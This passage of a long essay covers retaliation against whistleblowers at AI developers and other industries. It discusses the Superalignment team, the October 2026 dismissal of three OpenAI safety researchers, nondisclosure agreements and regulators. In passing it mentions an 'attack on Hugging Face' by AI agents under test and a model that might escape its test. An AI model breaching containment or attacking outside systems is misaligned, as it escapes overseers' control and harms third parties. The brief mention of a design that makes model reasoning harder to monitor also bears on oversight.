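| Source | Whom it counts | What counts as retaliation | Rate |
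|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck, Morse and Zingales | Named employees who exposed fraud at a large company | Dismissal, forced resignation or significantly changed duties, as the employee described it | 82% |
| Merit Systems Protection Board | Federal staff who reported wrongdoing and thought others had identified them | Threats or acts of reprisal, as the employee saw it | About a third |
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative | US workers who reported misconduct of any kind | Anything the employee saw as retaliation, including a cold shoulder from colleagues | 79% |

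The 82% and the 79% measure very different harms, since losing a job is far worse than social exclusion at work. Retaliation by American managers also seems unlikely to have nearly quadrupled in seven years, so some of the rise may come from changes in the survey or in what workers regard as retaliation. All three figures rely on employees' own accounts, and employees can be wrong about why a manager acted.

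The fraud study also covers few employees, because they exposed only about one in six of the frauds that someone other than the company revealed. It leaves out everyone who solved a problem quietly, so it can make speaking up look more dangerous than it usually is.

Suppose 1,000 employees each report a problem. Managers fix 900 of the problems but punish 45 (5%) of the employees who reported them. They ignore the other 100 employees, who go public, and punish 80 (80%) of them. The overall rate of punishment is 12.5%, but a researcher who starts from public scandals will find 80%. The overall rate is the better guide for someone deciding whether to raise a concern, and the 80% rate is the better guide for someone whose managers have already ignored them.

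Other gaps make the measured rates too low. People who expect severe punishment may never report anything. Some people punished by their company sign settlements and stop talking, and a survey of employed people misses anyone who lost a job and hasn't found another. None of these samples was designed to cover safety staff at AI developers, so they are only a rough guide to what such staff should expect.

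### The Superalignment team

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led it. The company promised to give the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

The promise covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, so even if OpenAI kept it, that amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more. If the total doubled each year, the share would fall to 10% after one year and 5% after two.

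Leike and Sutskever resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Several people familiar with the team told reporters that it never got the amount it was promised. OpenAI dissolved the team and said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also left the company, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff working on the long-term safety of the most powerful systems had gone.

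Leaders can overrule a team like this without answering its memos. If researchers think a training method is unsafe but can't get the computing power to test it, they have to argue their case without the results a test might have given them. From outside, it's hard to tell whether managers meant to weaken the team or gave the computing power to projects that would earn money sooner, but the effect on the evidence is much the same. A promise of resources would protect a team better if the company stated it as a share of current computing power and published what the team actually received.

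### Telling retaliation from discipline

A dismissal soon after a complaint is often the first sign of retaliation. Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots. According to the lawsuit he filed in November 2025, the company fired him days after his most direct warnings that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure said it had dismissed him for poor performance and called his allegations false.

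Timing alone can mislead, though. Someone already in trouble at work may start reporting problems as the relationship breaks down, and safety staff raise concerns so often that almost any dismissal will come soon after one. Records from before the first complaint are therefore more useful. Attaullah Baig, a former security manager at WhatsApp, sued its owner Meta in September 2025. He says his performance reviews turned negative after he first warned that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data. Meta says it dismissed him for poor performance, that senior engineers had independently judged his work to be below standard, and that the Labor Department rejected his earlier complaint. Reviews written before his first warning would help show which account is right.

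Outsiders have more trouble learning how the company treats comparable colleagues, but this is usually more informative. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, who led its product policy team and had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague. She called this absolutely false, and OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. To judge between these accounts, we would need to know how OpenAI has handled similar accusations against executives who supported its product plans.

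It also matters whether the company can identify the rule the employee broke, and whether the employee could have known about it. A changing explanation is a bad sign. Gruendel's lawsuit alleges that Figure gave him a vague reason about a change in business direction. Figure later told the press that his performance was poor.

Many American whistleblower laws weigh this evidence with a two-step test. First, the employee has to show that a protected report contributed to the punishment. The report can be one of several reasons, and in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) the Supreme Court held that under one of these laws the employee doesn't have to prove that the employer wanted revenge. If the employee succeeds, the employer has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the report. This is a higher standard than "more likely than not".

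Suppose a tester reports a dangerous flaw. Her annoyed manager orders a check of her expenses, which finds that she charged a family holiday to the company, and the company dismisses her. Her report contributed to her dismissal, because nobody would have checked otherwise. The company can still win the case if it dismisses everyone it catches doing this, but it will probably lose if two colleagues who did the same got only a warning.

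The second step puts the burden of proof on the company, which is reasonable because the company holds the personnel records. In the Challenger teleconference, the burden ended up on the engineers.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Two of the three researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped OpenAI investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak also dealt with technical matters for METR, the organisation whose assessors examined the agents' messages. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

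The events that led to their dismissal apparently began on September 1, 2026, when the news site The Information published an article about Astra, then OpenAI's newest model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal account, says the article described a design that improves performance but makes the model's reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and looked for the source. That month, its security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

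OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher then at Redwood Research, which had supplied one of the three assessors for the Hugging Face inquiry. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company found they had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with him.

On October 1 OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three researchers. A spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Bot Mutiny noted two days later that the company did not say what the information was or who had received it (*OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026).

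The researchers replied on October 8 with a four-page public letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They denied leaking to The Information or doing anything wrong in their dealings with METR. They asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its models' reasoning and to keep its promise to let outside assessors work inside the company. They also worried that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify giving those assessors less access.

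Each of them also described what OpenAI had told them, and Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, collected their accounts:

- Korbak says the head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him, and a guard walked him out. The reason, which he got only verbally, was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
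- Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to remove it, which it never finished doing.
- Balesni says OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The letter adds that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

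OpenAI responded on October 9 in a post quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It wrote that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but did not connect this to METR or Hugging Face.

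These statements conflict less than they seem to. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. OpenAI's phrase, mishandling information outside procedures, could cover a leak, but it could also cover opening an email account or sending an edited document without approval. Balesni evidently shared some materials, so part of the dispute may be about whether they were still sensitive after he edited them, and who had the authority to decide.

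On October 29, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman. They asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to answer 11 sets of questions by November 13. They wanted to know what the three had shared and with whom, why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. According to Constantin, the lawmakers also said that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter from Casar had left out the two employees who warned executives about monitoring before the Hugging Face breach.

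### Applying the test to the October case

The timing fits both explanations. OpenAI dismissed the three about five weeks after METR published its report, and three weeks after Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) released a letter saying the company might have limited the outside audit. A company that resented the audit might have dismissed them at about that time. But the dismissals also came a month after the Astra article, and a leak investigation could plausibly take that long.

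According to the Journal, the investigation began with a newspaper-style leak, not with a concern that any of the three had raised, which helps OpenAI's case somewhat. OpenAI also had good reason to be strict about secrets, since its employees had complained for years that it was too lax.

Leak investigations tend to catch people who talk to outsiders, and at an AI developer many of those people are safety staff. Suppose 5% of employees in every department have broken a rule about messaging. If the security team checks only the phones of people who talk to safety organisations, it will catch only people who talk to those organisations, even though they break the rule no more often than other employees. It would therefore help to know whose phones OpenAI checked, and what it did about similar breaches by staff who talk to investors, suppliers or journalists.

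The disappearing messages are weak evidence for either side. People use that setting to hide misconduct, but also as a routine precaution. It would have deleted any messages that might have cleared or incriminated the researchers. Whether using it broke a rule depends on OpenAI's policy at the time.

OpenAI calls its policies clear but has not publicly identified the ones the researchers broke. This matters most for Korbak. His dismissal looks like discipline if he ignored written company rules about what he could tell METR, but much more like retaliation if OpenAI had asked him to help METR and later decided that he had been too helpful. Wang's case depends instead mainly on whether, and why, she opened the executive's email after she stopped needing it for recruiting, since having a working password doesn't by itself give someone permission to read the messages.

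Under the two-step test, Korbak would probably have the easiest first step if a court accepted his conversations with METR as a report the law protects, because by his account OpenAI gave those conversations as its reason for dismissing him. OpenAI could reply that it objected to how he communicated, not to his raising concerns. It would then need to show that it would have dismissed an employee who handled information in the same way while talking to, say, a chip supplier. Balesni and Wang would need other evidence to connect their dismissals to their safety work. The answer could differ among the three, and one public phrase about a breach of trust doesn't show whether OpenAI had the same grounds for each.

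OpenAI fired another safety researcher over an alleged leak in April 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that he also said he had refused to sign a staff letter demanding that the board resign, and had written a memo about what he saw as poor security. The similarity may mean that OpenAI uses rules about information to remove critics, or that safety researchers break those rules more often than most because they often want to compare notes with people outside. A record of how the company treated leaks by other staff would help to show which explanation is right.

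Whatever the truth, the lack of detail affects the people who still work at OpenAI. If OpenAI said that Korbak had sent a particular kind of file without approval, his colleagues could stop sending such files and keep talking to METR. Since they know only that he communicated with METR in some unacceptable way, their safest course is to talk to METR as little as possible. Forlini quotes Wang as warning that employees who work closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". That is her interpretation, but a cautious employee could reach it without assuming that OpenAI meant to frighten anyone.

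OpenAI may have legitimate reasons for saying little, such as the researchers' privacy, possible lawsuits, or secrets in the files, but none of these prevents it from showing the evidence to someone independent. Casar's letter can't compel an answer, and OpenAI doesn't depend on a single government customer as Thiokol did. The board's Safety and Security Committee, to which the researchers addressed their letter, could ask for the investigation file, compare the dismissals with how the company has treated other breaches, and report only whether they were consistent.

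## Nondisclosure agreements and the duty of confidentiality

People who resign or are dismissed from a company usually still have some duty of confidentiality. The duty may come from a statute, a contract they signed on their first day, or one they signed to get severance pay. These duties restrict different kinds of speech, and a court may refuse to enforce them for different reasons.

### Four restraints

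Suppose the tester from the earlier example, who had five days to check whether a model would help with biological weapons, has since left the company. She could publish the prompts that got dangerous answers from the model. She could tell a journalist that she had only five days. Or she could say, using only public information, that her former employer is reckless.

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. American law forbids employees to disclose one improperly, even if they never signed anything. A safety tester's prompts might qualify as trade secrets. The length of her test probably wouldn't, but a nondisclosure agreement could cover it anyway. A non-disparagement clause would forbid her to call the company reckless, even though saying so reveals no secret. The company could also make part of her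 pay depend on her silence, so that she would lose money by making any of these statements even if none were forbidden.

| Restraint | What it forbids | What a court may refuse to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-secret duty | Disclosing or using valuable information that the owner keeps secret | Claims about information that is already public, or that someone gave in confidence to an official or lawyer to report a suspected offence |
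| Nondisclosure agreement | Sharing the information the contract specifies, whether or not it is a trade secret | Terms that block reports to the authorities, or that cover almost anything a person learned at work |
| Non-disparagement clause | Criticism, even if it is true and reveals nothing | Terms that hide unlawful conduct at work, or that someone signed under duress |
| Pay that depends on silence | Nothing directly | Taking back pay the person has already earned, or penalties far larger than the likely harm |

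### Jeffrey Wigand and Brown & Williamson

Brown & Williamson dismissed Wigand, its head of research, in March 1993. According to Marie Brenner's 1996 account in Vanity Fair, he left with severance pay, health insurance and a duty of confidentiality. Later that year the company accused him of breaching that duty and sued him. One of his daughters needed expensive medical care, and to keep the insurance he signed a stricter agreement that covered nearly everything he knew about the company.

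Wigand nevertheless began to help the Food and Drug Administration in secret. By the end of the summer of 1994, according to PBS, he had helped the agency get thousands of pages of evidence that cigarettes were devices for delivering a drug. In August 1995 he gave an interview to the CBS programme 60 Minutes. CBS had signed no agreement with Brown & Williamson, but its managers held the interview back because, according to a transcript on the website McSpotlight, they feared a multi-billion-dollar lawsuit for interfering with Wigand's confidentiality agreement.

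Brown & Williamson sued Wigand again in November 1995, and a Kentucky court ordered him not to disclose what he knew. Mississippi was suing 13 tobacco companies to make them pay for smoking-related illnesses, and he testified there for the state that month, although he risked punishment for contempt of court when he went home to Kentucky. The Seattle Times reported in *Tobacco Insider Interviewed* (1995) that the Mississippi judge had sealed the testimony until further notice. But the Wall Street Journal obtained and published it in January 1996, and CBS broadcast its interview with him soon afterwards.

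The lawsuit against Wigand ended on June 20, 1997, when the tobacco companies reached a $368 billion agreement with the attorneys general of 40 states. Dropping the suit was a condition of the deal, according to the National Whistleblower Center. PBS's *Former Vice President, Brown & Williamson Tobacco* calls his testimony the most important evidence to come from inside the industry.

Brown & Williamson argued that Wigand had accepted its money and insurance in return for his silence. The case ended in a settlement, so no court finally decided whether that agreement could lawfully keep him from talking about a danger to public health. Even a ruling in his favour would not have made up for what he lost. He had gone from a job paying $300,000 a year to teaching science at a school for $30,000, and his marriage had broken down.

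### Sarah Wynn-Williams and Meta

Facebook dismissed Sarah Wynn-Williams, its director of global public policy, on August 24, 2017. Two weeks later she signed a severance agreement that banned "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company, its executives and its staff. It also required disputes to be decided by a private arbitrator instead of a court.

In her lawsuit against Meta, *Complaint* (Wynn-Williams, 2026), she alleges that she had no reasonable alternative to signing. If she had refused, she says, she would have lost health insurance for herself and her two children while she was still dealing with the effects of a life-threatening childbirth, and she could not have claimed back more than $300,000 in business expenses she had paid herself. Meta told the broadcaster KQED that it had dismissed her for poor performance and toxic behaviour. It also points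 out that she took $780,000 when she signed, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*.

In March 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams published a memoir, *Careless People*, which accuses her former supervisor at Meta of sexual harassment and the company of courting Chinese officials. Meta began an arbitration on March 7 and asked for an order to stop the book. An emergency arbitrator held a hearing on March 11 without her. She alleges that Meta had sent the notice to an email address she had not used in years. On March 12 the arbitrator found that Meta was likely to win its contract claim and ordered her to stop promoting the book, stop criticising Meta and retract what she had already said. PPC Land, an advertising technology news site, has published a detailed timeline based on her complaint.

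The arbitrator could not stop Macmillan from publishing the book, which became a number one bestseller in the United States, because Macmillan had never signed the severance agreement. CBS had not signed Wigand's confidentiality agreement either, but it held back his interview in 1995, so a contract can also silence outsiders if they are afraid enough of being sued over it.

*‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year to enforce her silence* quotes a statement from Meta calling the book "divorced from reality" and full of false claims (Ortutay, 2026). But Meta didn't have to prove this to the arbitrator. It would lose a defamation case over any true statement, but a true statement can still breach the non-disparagement clause. The arbitrator's order applies whether or not the book's author believes what she says is true.

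The order also limited whom she could warn. On March 31, 2025, the arbitrator refused to lift it and wrote that she was not permitted to have "informal discussions with legislators in the United States and Europe". She testified to the US Senate nine days later. Formal testimony has strong legal protection, but lawmakers often choose witnesses after talking with them informally.

A year later Meta asked for penalties of $1,500 for each breach of the order, citing public events where, by her account, she had mentioned neither Meta nor the book. In May 2026 she sat silently on a panel at the Hay Festival in Wales, and Meta asked for immediate sanctions because critics of the company were on it too. She sued in a federal court in California on June 25. At a hearing on August 20, she asked the judge to throw out the order, and Meta replied that she had agreed to arbitrate such disputes. The arbitrator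 had scheduled the full hearing for October. On December 4, *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) described her as still under the order.

Meta has a reasonable point that an experienced executive accepted a large sum in return for a promise. Applying that promise to a panel on which she said nothing is much harder to defend. Arbitration is also mostly private, so other employees can't easily find out what a clause like hers covers until a company enforces it against them.

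### OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the exit agreement OpenAI gave departing employees contained nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms. In a passage quoted by Willison, Piper wrote that the agreement barred them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even admitting it existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign it, or later broke it, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

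OpenAI's termination letter gave people 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their stake in the company. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, which is little time to find a lawyer and understand a long contract. Wigand and Wynn-Williams got severance pay in return for signing, whereas OpenAI's employees were signing mainly to keep something they already owned.

Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the reply, in which he also wrote that the provision should never have been in any document and that he had not known about it. Gizmodo noted that some of the documents with such provisions reportedly carried the signatures of Altman, the chief strategy officer and a former head of personnel. This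 doesn't prove that he knew, because executives do sign papers they haven't read closely, but he had the authority to find out.

OpenAI reversed its policy within about a week. It told former employees that it would not cancel their equity whether or not they had signed, removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers, and released most people from the clauses they had already signed. It did not release people whose agreements also included a promise by the company not to criticise them.

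In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the laws that protect investors. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to give up their right to a financial reward for reporting wrongdoing and to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make legally protected reports, and that it had already changed its exit paperwork.

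AI developers don't routinely publish their exit agreements, so outsiders mostly rely on what the companies promise about them. OpenAI's promise dates from 2024. Anthropic admitted in July 2024 that some of its past agreements had included non-disparagement terms, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. That October, it promised in its safety framework that no such clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed. Meta's board told shareholders in 2022 that the company did not require non-disparagement clauses that would stop staff discussing "workplace conduct", a phrase that may not cover a researcher's concern that a model is dangerous. Google DeepMind and xAI have published less about how they treat departing staff.

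Even the better promises leave nondisclosure agreements in place. A former employee may then be free to call a safeguard inadequate but not to disclose the test result that shows why. The company can reply that the critic has offered no evidence.

### What it costs to speak when equity is at stake

Suppose a former employee has vested equity worth $2 million and thinks there is a 10% chance that the company will cancel it if she criticises the company. The expected cost of speaking is $200,000. Few people would pay that much to publish an article, so she will probably keep quiet without the company having to take any action.

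Altman's assurance that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity doesn't show that the clause was harmless. The company would have had no reason to cancel equity if nobody had wanted to criticise it, or if the clause had frightened every critic into silence.

For most people $200,000 is too low an estimate of the cost, because losing nearly everything hurts much more than losing a small part. Suppose the former employee has another $400,000 in savings, for a total of $2.4 million. Economists often assume that losing a given percentage of your wealth is about equally painful however rich you are. On that assumption, the risk is as bad for her as dropping for certain to

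2.4^0.9 × 0.4^0.1 ≈ 2.01 million dollars.

That is a loss of about $390,000, almost twice the expected cost. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, faced a real choice of this kind. He told the New York Times that he had refused to sign the exit agreement even though he stood to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. He kept the equity because OpenAI reversed its position.

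The expected cost depends on what the employee believes the company will do. A clear public promise that lowers her estimate from 10% to 1% reduces the cost to $20,000, but a private decision never to enforce the clause doesn't reduce it at all, because she doesn't know about it. Even if she doesn't expect her shares to be cancelled, she may worry about selling them, since shares in a private company are hard to sell without its cooperation.

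An agreement can instead charge a fixed amount for each breach. Meta is seeking $50,000 from Wynn-Williams for each alleged violation of her severance agreement. At that rate, 40 critical remarks would cost $2 million, the same as the equity in the example. But a charge for each remark gives someone a reason to stop after every one, which the loss of equity doesn't do once the equity is gone.

Equity that has not yet vested mostly discourages people from leaving. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months and published a widely read warning. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that employees had to stay for six months before any equity vested. By leaving early he gave up a stake in the company, but he also had no Anthropic shares that anyone could threaten to take away. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. His lack of Anthropic shares makes it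 unlikely that he was protecting an investment in the company, though it doesn't show whether his warning was right.

Dismissed employees also lose their unvested equity. When Facebook dismissed Wynn-Williams, she forfeited 13,167 stock units, which she says would now be worth about $8 million. Staff who expect to lose that much for annoying their managers have a strong reason to stay quiet while they are employed, even if no clause in their contracts mentions speech.

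### What the law refuses to enforce

Since 2011, SEC Rule 21F-17 has forbidden anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also covers private companies. In 2023 the agency fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 for exit agreements that made departing employees give up whistleblower rewards. The agency does not have to find someone the contract silenced, which is sensible because such people are unlikely to come forward.

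The SEC rule would help a researcher who believes an AI developer has lied to investors about its safety work. It would help much less if the researcher believes a model is dangerous but the company has told investors the truth.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from trade-secret claims when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers disclosures in court papers filed under seal. The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to a journalist, or to an independent researcher who isn't a lawyer or an official. Because it applies only to claims under trade-secret law, a company might still sue for breach of contract. Employers have to mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements or lose the right to some damages. This requirement helps because a worried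 employee is much more likely to read her contract than the statute.

California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are based, sets further limits:

- A company may not have a rule that stops employees from reporting what they reasonably believe is a violation of law to the government.
- Under the Silenced No More Act, in force since January 2022, an exit agreement may not stop people from discussing unlawful acts at work, such as harassment.
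- Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, a frontier AI developer may not use a contract to stop staff who manage critical safety risks from telling the state attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.
- Courts can refuse to enforce a fixed penalty for breaking a contract if it was unreasonable when the two sides agreed to it.

Earned pay also has more protection than unearned pay. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the California Supreme Court let a company keep an employee's restricted shares because he had resigned before they vested and so had not earned them. By the same reasoning, a company would find it harder to justify canceling vested shares, though this could depend on the wording of the share plan.

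Wynn-Williams's case shows how easily someone can fall outside these protections. She signed her agreement in 2017, more than four years before the Silenced No More Act took effect, which may be why she also relies on duress and on Meta's later public promises. Federal labour law protects workers who discuss their working conditions, but it excludes supervisors, whom it defines partly by their use of independent judgement. She stresses that she needed executives' approval to hire staff or spend her budget, probably to show that she wasn't a supervisor. The head of a safety team at an AI developer might have to make the same argument.

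A clause can keep people quiet even if a court would refuse to enforce it. To find out whether it is enforceable, an employee may have to break it, pay lawyers for years and risk being wrong. In the example above, a 10% chance of losing the equity could come entirely from uncertainty about how a judge would rule.

### Secrets worth keeping

If Wigand had published everything he knew, Brown & Williamson might have lost money and rivals might have copied its cigarettes, but it is hard to see how a member of the public could have used the information to kill people. AI safety staff may know things that someone could use that way. For example, a tester who has found a reliable way to make a model explain how to grow a pathogen can't safely publish it as proof that the safeguards fail.

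A developer that limits what its staff can show outsiders may be protecting its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, rather than hiding something embarrassing. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and details of the developer's security could help a thief get them. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) favour letting outsiders check whether companies follow their own safety rules, but they take this risk seriously. They cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, someone at Amazon Web Services noticed a flaw during a security review and later used it to access data from the bank Capital One.

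Secrecy can still protect much more than dangerous information. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal (2019) discusses software that discriminates in decisions about jobs, credit and criminal justice. She argues that the people harmed by this software often can't examine it because companies own it and keep it secret. In her view, stronger protection for whistleblowers could partly make up for this. She cites Christopher Wylie, who risked liability under his nondisclosure agreements when he revealed how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data. Federal inquiries followed his disclosure.

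Safety is a strong reason to keep a method of making a weapon confidential, but a weak reason to hide the fact that testers had five days to look for such a method. It is no reason for a non-disparagement clause, because a nondisclosure agreement can already protect every real secret. A company that also wants a non-disparagement clause has to justify it on other grounds, such as ending a bitter dispute with one employee. That could justify both sides staying silent about the dispute, but hardly about the safety of a product.

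A rule could protect both kinds of interest if it depended on the harm the information could do and on who receives it. It might look like this:

| Information | Who may receive it |
|---|---|
| The employee's opinion, and the fact that they objected | Anyone |
| How long a test took, or whether the company followed its own safety framework | Anyone, after the company has had a few days to point out dangerous details |
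| Security flaws nobody has fixed, or methods for making weapons | Officials, lawyers and outside assessors with secure ways to handle them |
| Model weights | Nobody outside, though an assessor could examine the model at the company |

The hard part is deciding what is dangerous. If the company decides, it can describe every embarrassing fact as a security risk. But a frustrated employee could misjudge how a skilled attacker might use a detail that looks harmless. OpenAI and the researchers it dismissed in October 2026 seem to disagree about this kind of question. An independent reviewer could decide, with a deadline of perhaps five working days, after which the employee would be free to publish. The deadline would matter a great deal, because the US government has long reviewed the writings of former intelligence officers for secrets, and authors often complain of long delays.

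Homewood and colleagues describe practical ways to show sensitive material to a small number of people. A company can vet the reviewers, have them read documents in a secure room, and record which files they open. Employees could read a lightly redacted version of the results under a nondisclosure agreement. More people could then notice a problem, because without the agreement the company might show the results only to its board.

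Records of who opened which file can also expose a whistleblower. US Senator Grassley (2026) published a letter from lawyers for Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, two Meta researchers who had anonymously given Congress documents about risks to children. The lawyers allege that Meta could identify the two men from file-access logs and codes hidden in documents, and that it then dismissed them. Meta had told DeFriez that his job was cut in a reorganisation. An AI developer could hardly protect its model weights without similar logs, but it could let its security staff search the logs for signs of theft and forbid them to search for whoever gave a safety report to a body legally allowed to receive it.

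## Regulators, lawmakers and outside assessors who can receive a warning

An employee who can't persuade their managers needs someone outside the company who can lawfully receive the warning and has the power to act on it. The older cases had several outside recipients, but some of them had very little power over the product despite having plenty of evidence.

### Who acted on the old warnings

On the night of January 27, 1986, nobody outside NASA and Thiokol could have stopped the Challenger launch the next day. President Reagan set up a commission under William Rogers six days after the accident. It could question witnesses and get NASA's records, but it could only recommend changes. Within two weeks of the accident, Allan McDonald told the commission about Thiokol's written advice against launching. Redesigned boosters flew in September 1988.

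Tobacco researchers could take their warnings to two main bodies in Washington, Congress and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress could call witnesses and publish documents. In April 1994, under questioning at a hearing, Philip Morris agreed to release Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele from their confidentiality agreements, and they testified that month. Jeffrey Wigand secretly helped the FDA, which could regulate drugs and medical devices. In 1996 the agency declared that nicotine was a drug and that cigarettes were devices for delivering it. The tobacco companies sued, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Congress had never given the FDA power over cigarettes. Congress gave it that power in 2009, 15 years after Wigand began helping.

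Chemical companies had a duty that the tobacco companies lacked. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that gets information reasonably supporting the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately, even if the company has broken no other law. So when Richard Purdy, a 3M scientist, copied his resignation letter to the EPA, he was writing to an agency that was entitled to the information and could punish 3M for withholding it. The year after his letter, 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS. DuPont paid a $10.25 million penalty in 2005, without admitting liability, after the EPA accused it of withholding information about PFOA for more than 20 years. But the agency did not set its first national limits on the two chemicals in drinking water until 2024, 40 years after DuPont found PFOA in tap water.

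Frances Haugen had to fit her warning about Facebook to the concerns of a financial regulator. Before she left the company in May 2021, she copied thousands of pages of internal research and discussion. With lawyers from the non-profit Whistleblower Aid, she filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which punishes companies that mislead investors. Harm to teenage girls was not enough by itself, so she had to argue that Facebook's statements to shareholders contradicted its own research.

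This route gave her legal protection, since federal law forbids retaliation against people who report possible securities violations to the SEC. It did much less to change Instagram, and by the end of 2024 the SEC had announced no case based on her complaints. Facebook responded faster to publicity. The Wall Street Journal began publishing the documents in September 2021, and within two weeks Facebook paused its plans for a version of Instagram for children, although it maintained that the newspaper had misrepresented the research. Haugen testified to the Senate in October. State attorneys general, who can sue companies for deceiving consumers, opened an investigation in November and sued in 2023. Meta settled with them in August 2026.

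| Recipient | Main power | Received the information | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential Commission | Question witnesses and recommend changes | 1986 | Redesigned boosters fly (1988) | 2½ years |
| FDA | Regulate drugs and devices | 1994 | Congress extends its power to tobacco (2009) | 15 years |
| EPA | Demand data, fine companies, restrict chemicals | 1998 | 3M announces it will stop making PFOS (2000) | 2 years |
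| SEC | Punish misleading statements to investors | 2021 | No case announced by the end of 2024 | |
| State attorneys general | Sue over deception of consumers | 2021 | Meta settles (2026) | 5 years |

Even the two years at 3M would be a long time for a developer that releases a new model every few weeks. A warning about a particular model needs to reach someone who can act within weeks, and none of these agencies acted nearly that fast.

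### When the danger breaks no law

Thiokol could legally approve a launch in the cold, and tobacco companies could legally sell cigarettes. Much of what worries AI safety staff is also legal. No American statute specifies how well a company must monitor its AI agents during a test, or how much time testers must be given to look for dangerous abilities.

Most American whistleblower laws protect private employees only when they report a violation. Workers in aviation, nuclear power and finance have their own federal laws, each covering particular kinds of wrongdoing. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, imagine that before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI employee had seen that the model might escape from its test and had warned a government body. It's unclear whether current federal law would have protected that employee.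 The federal statute that protects warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" covers only government employees.

A law can close this gap by protecting people who report a danger, or by banning more of the conduct that creates it, so that they have a violation to report. California has done some of both.

### What SB 53 protects

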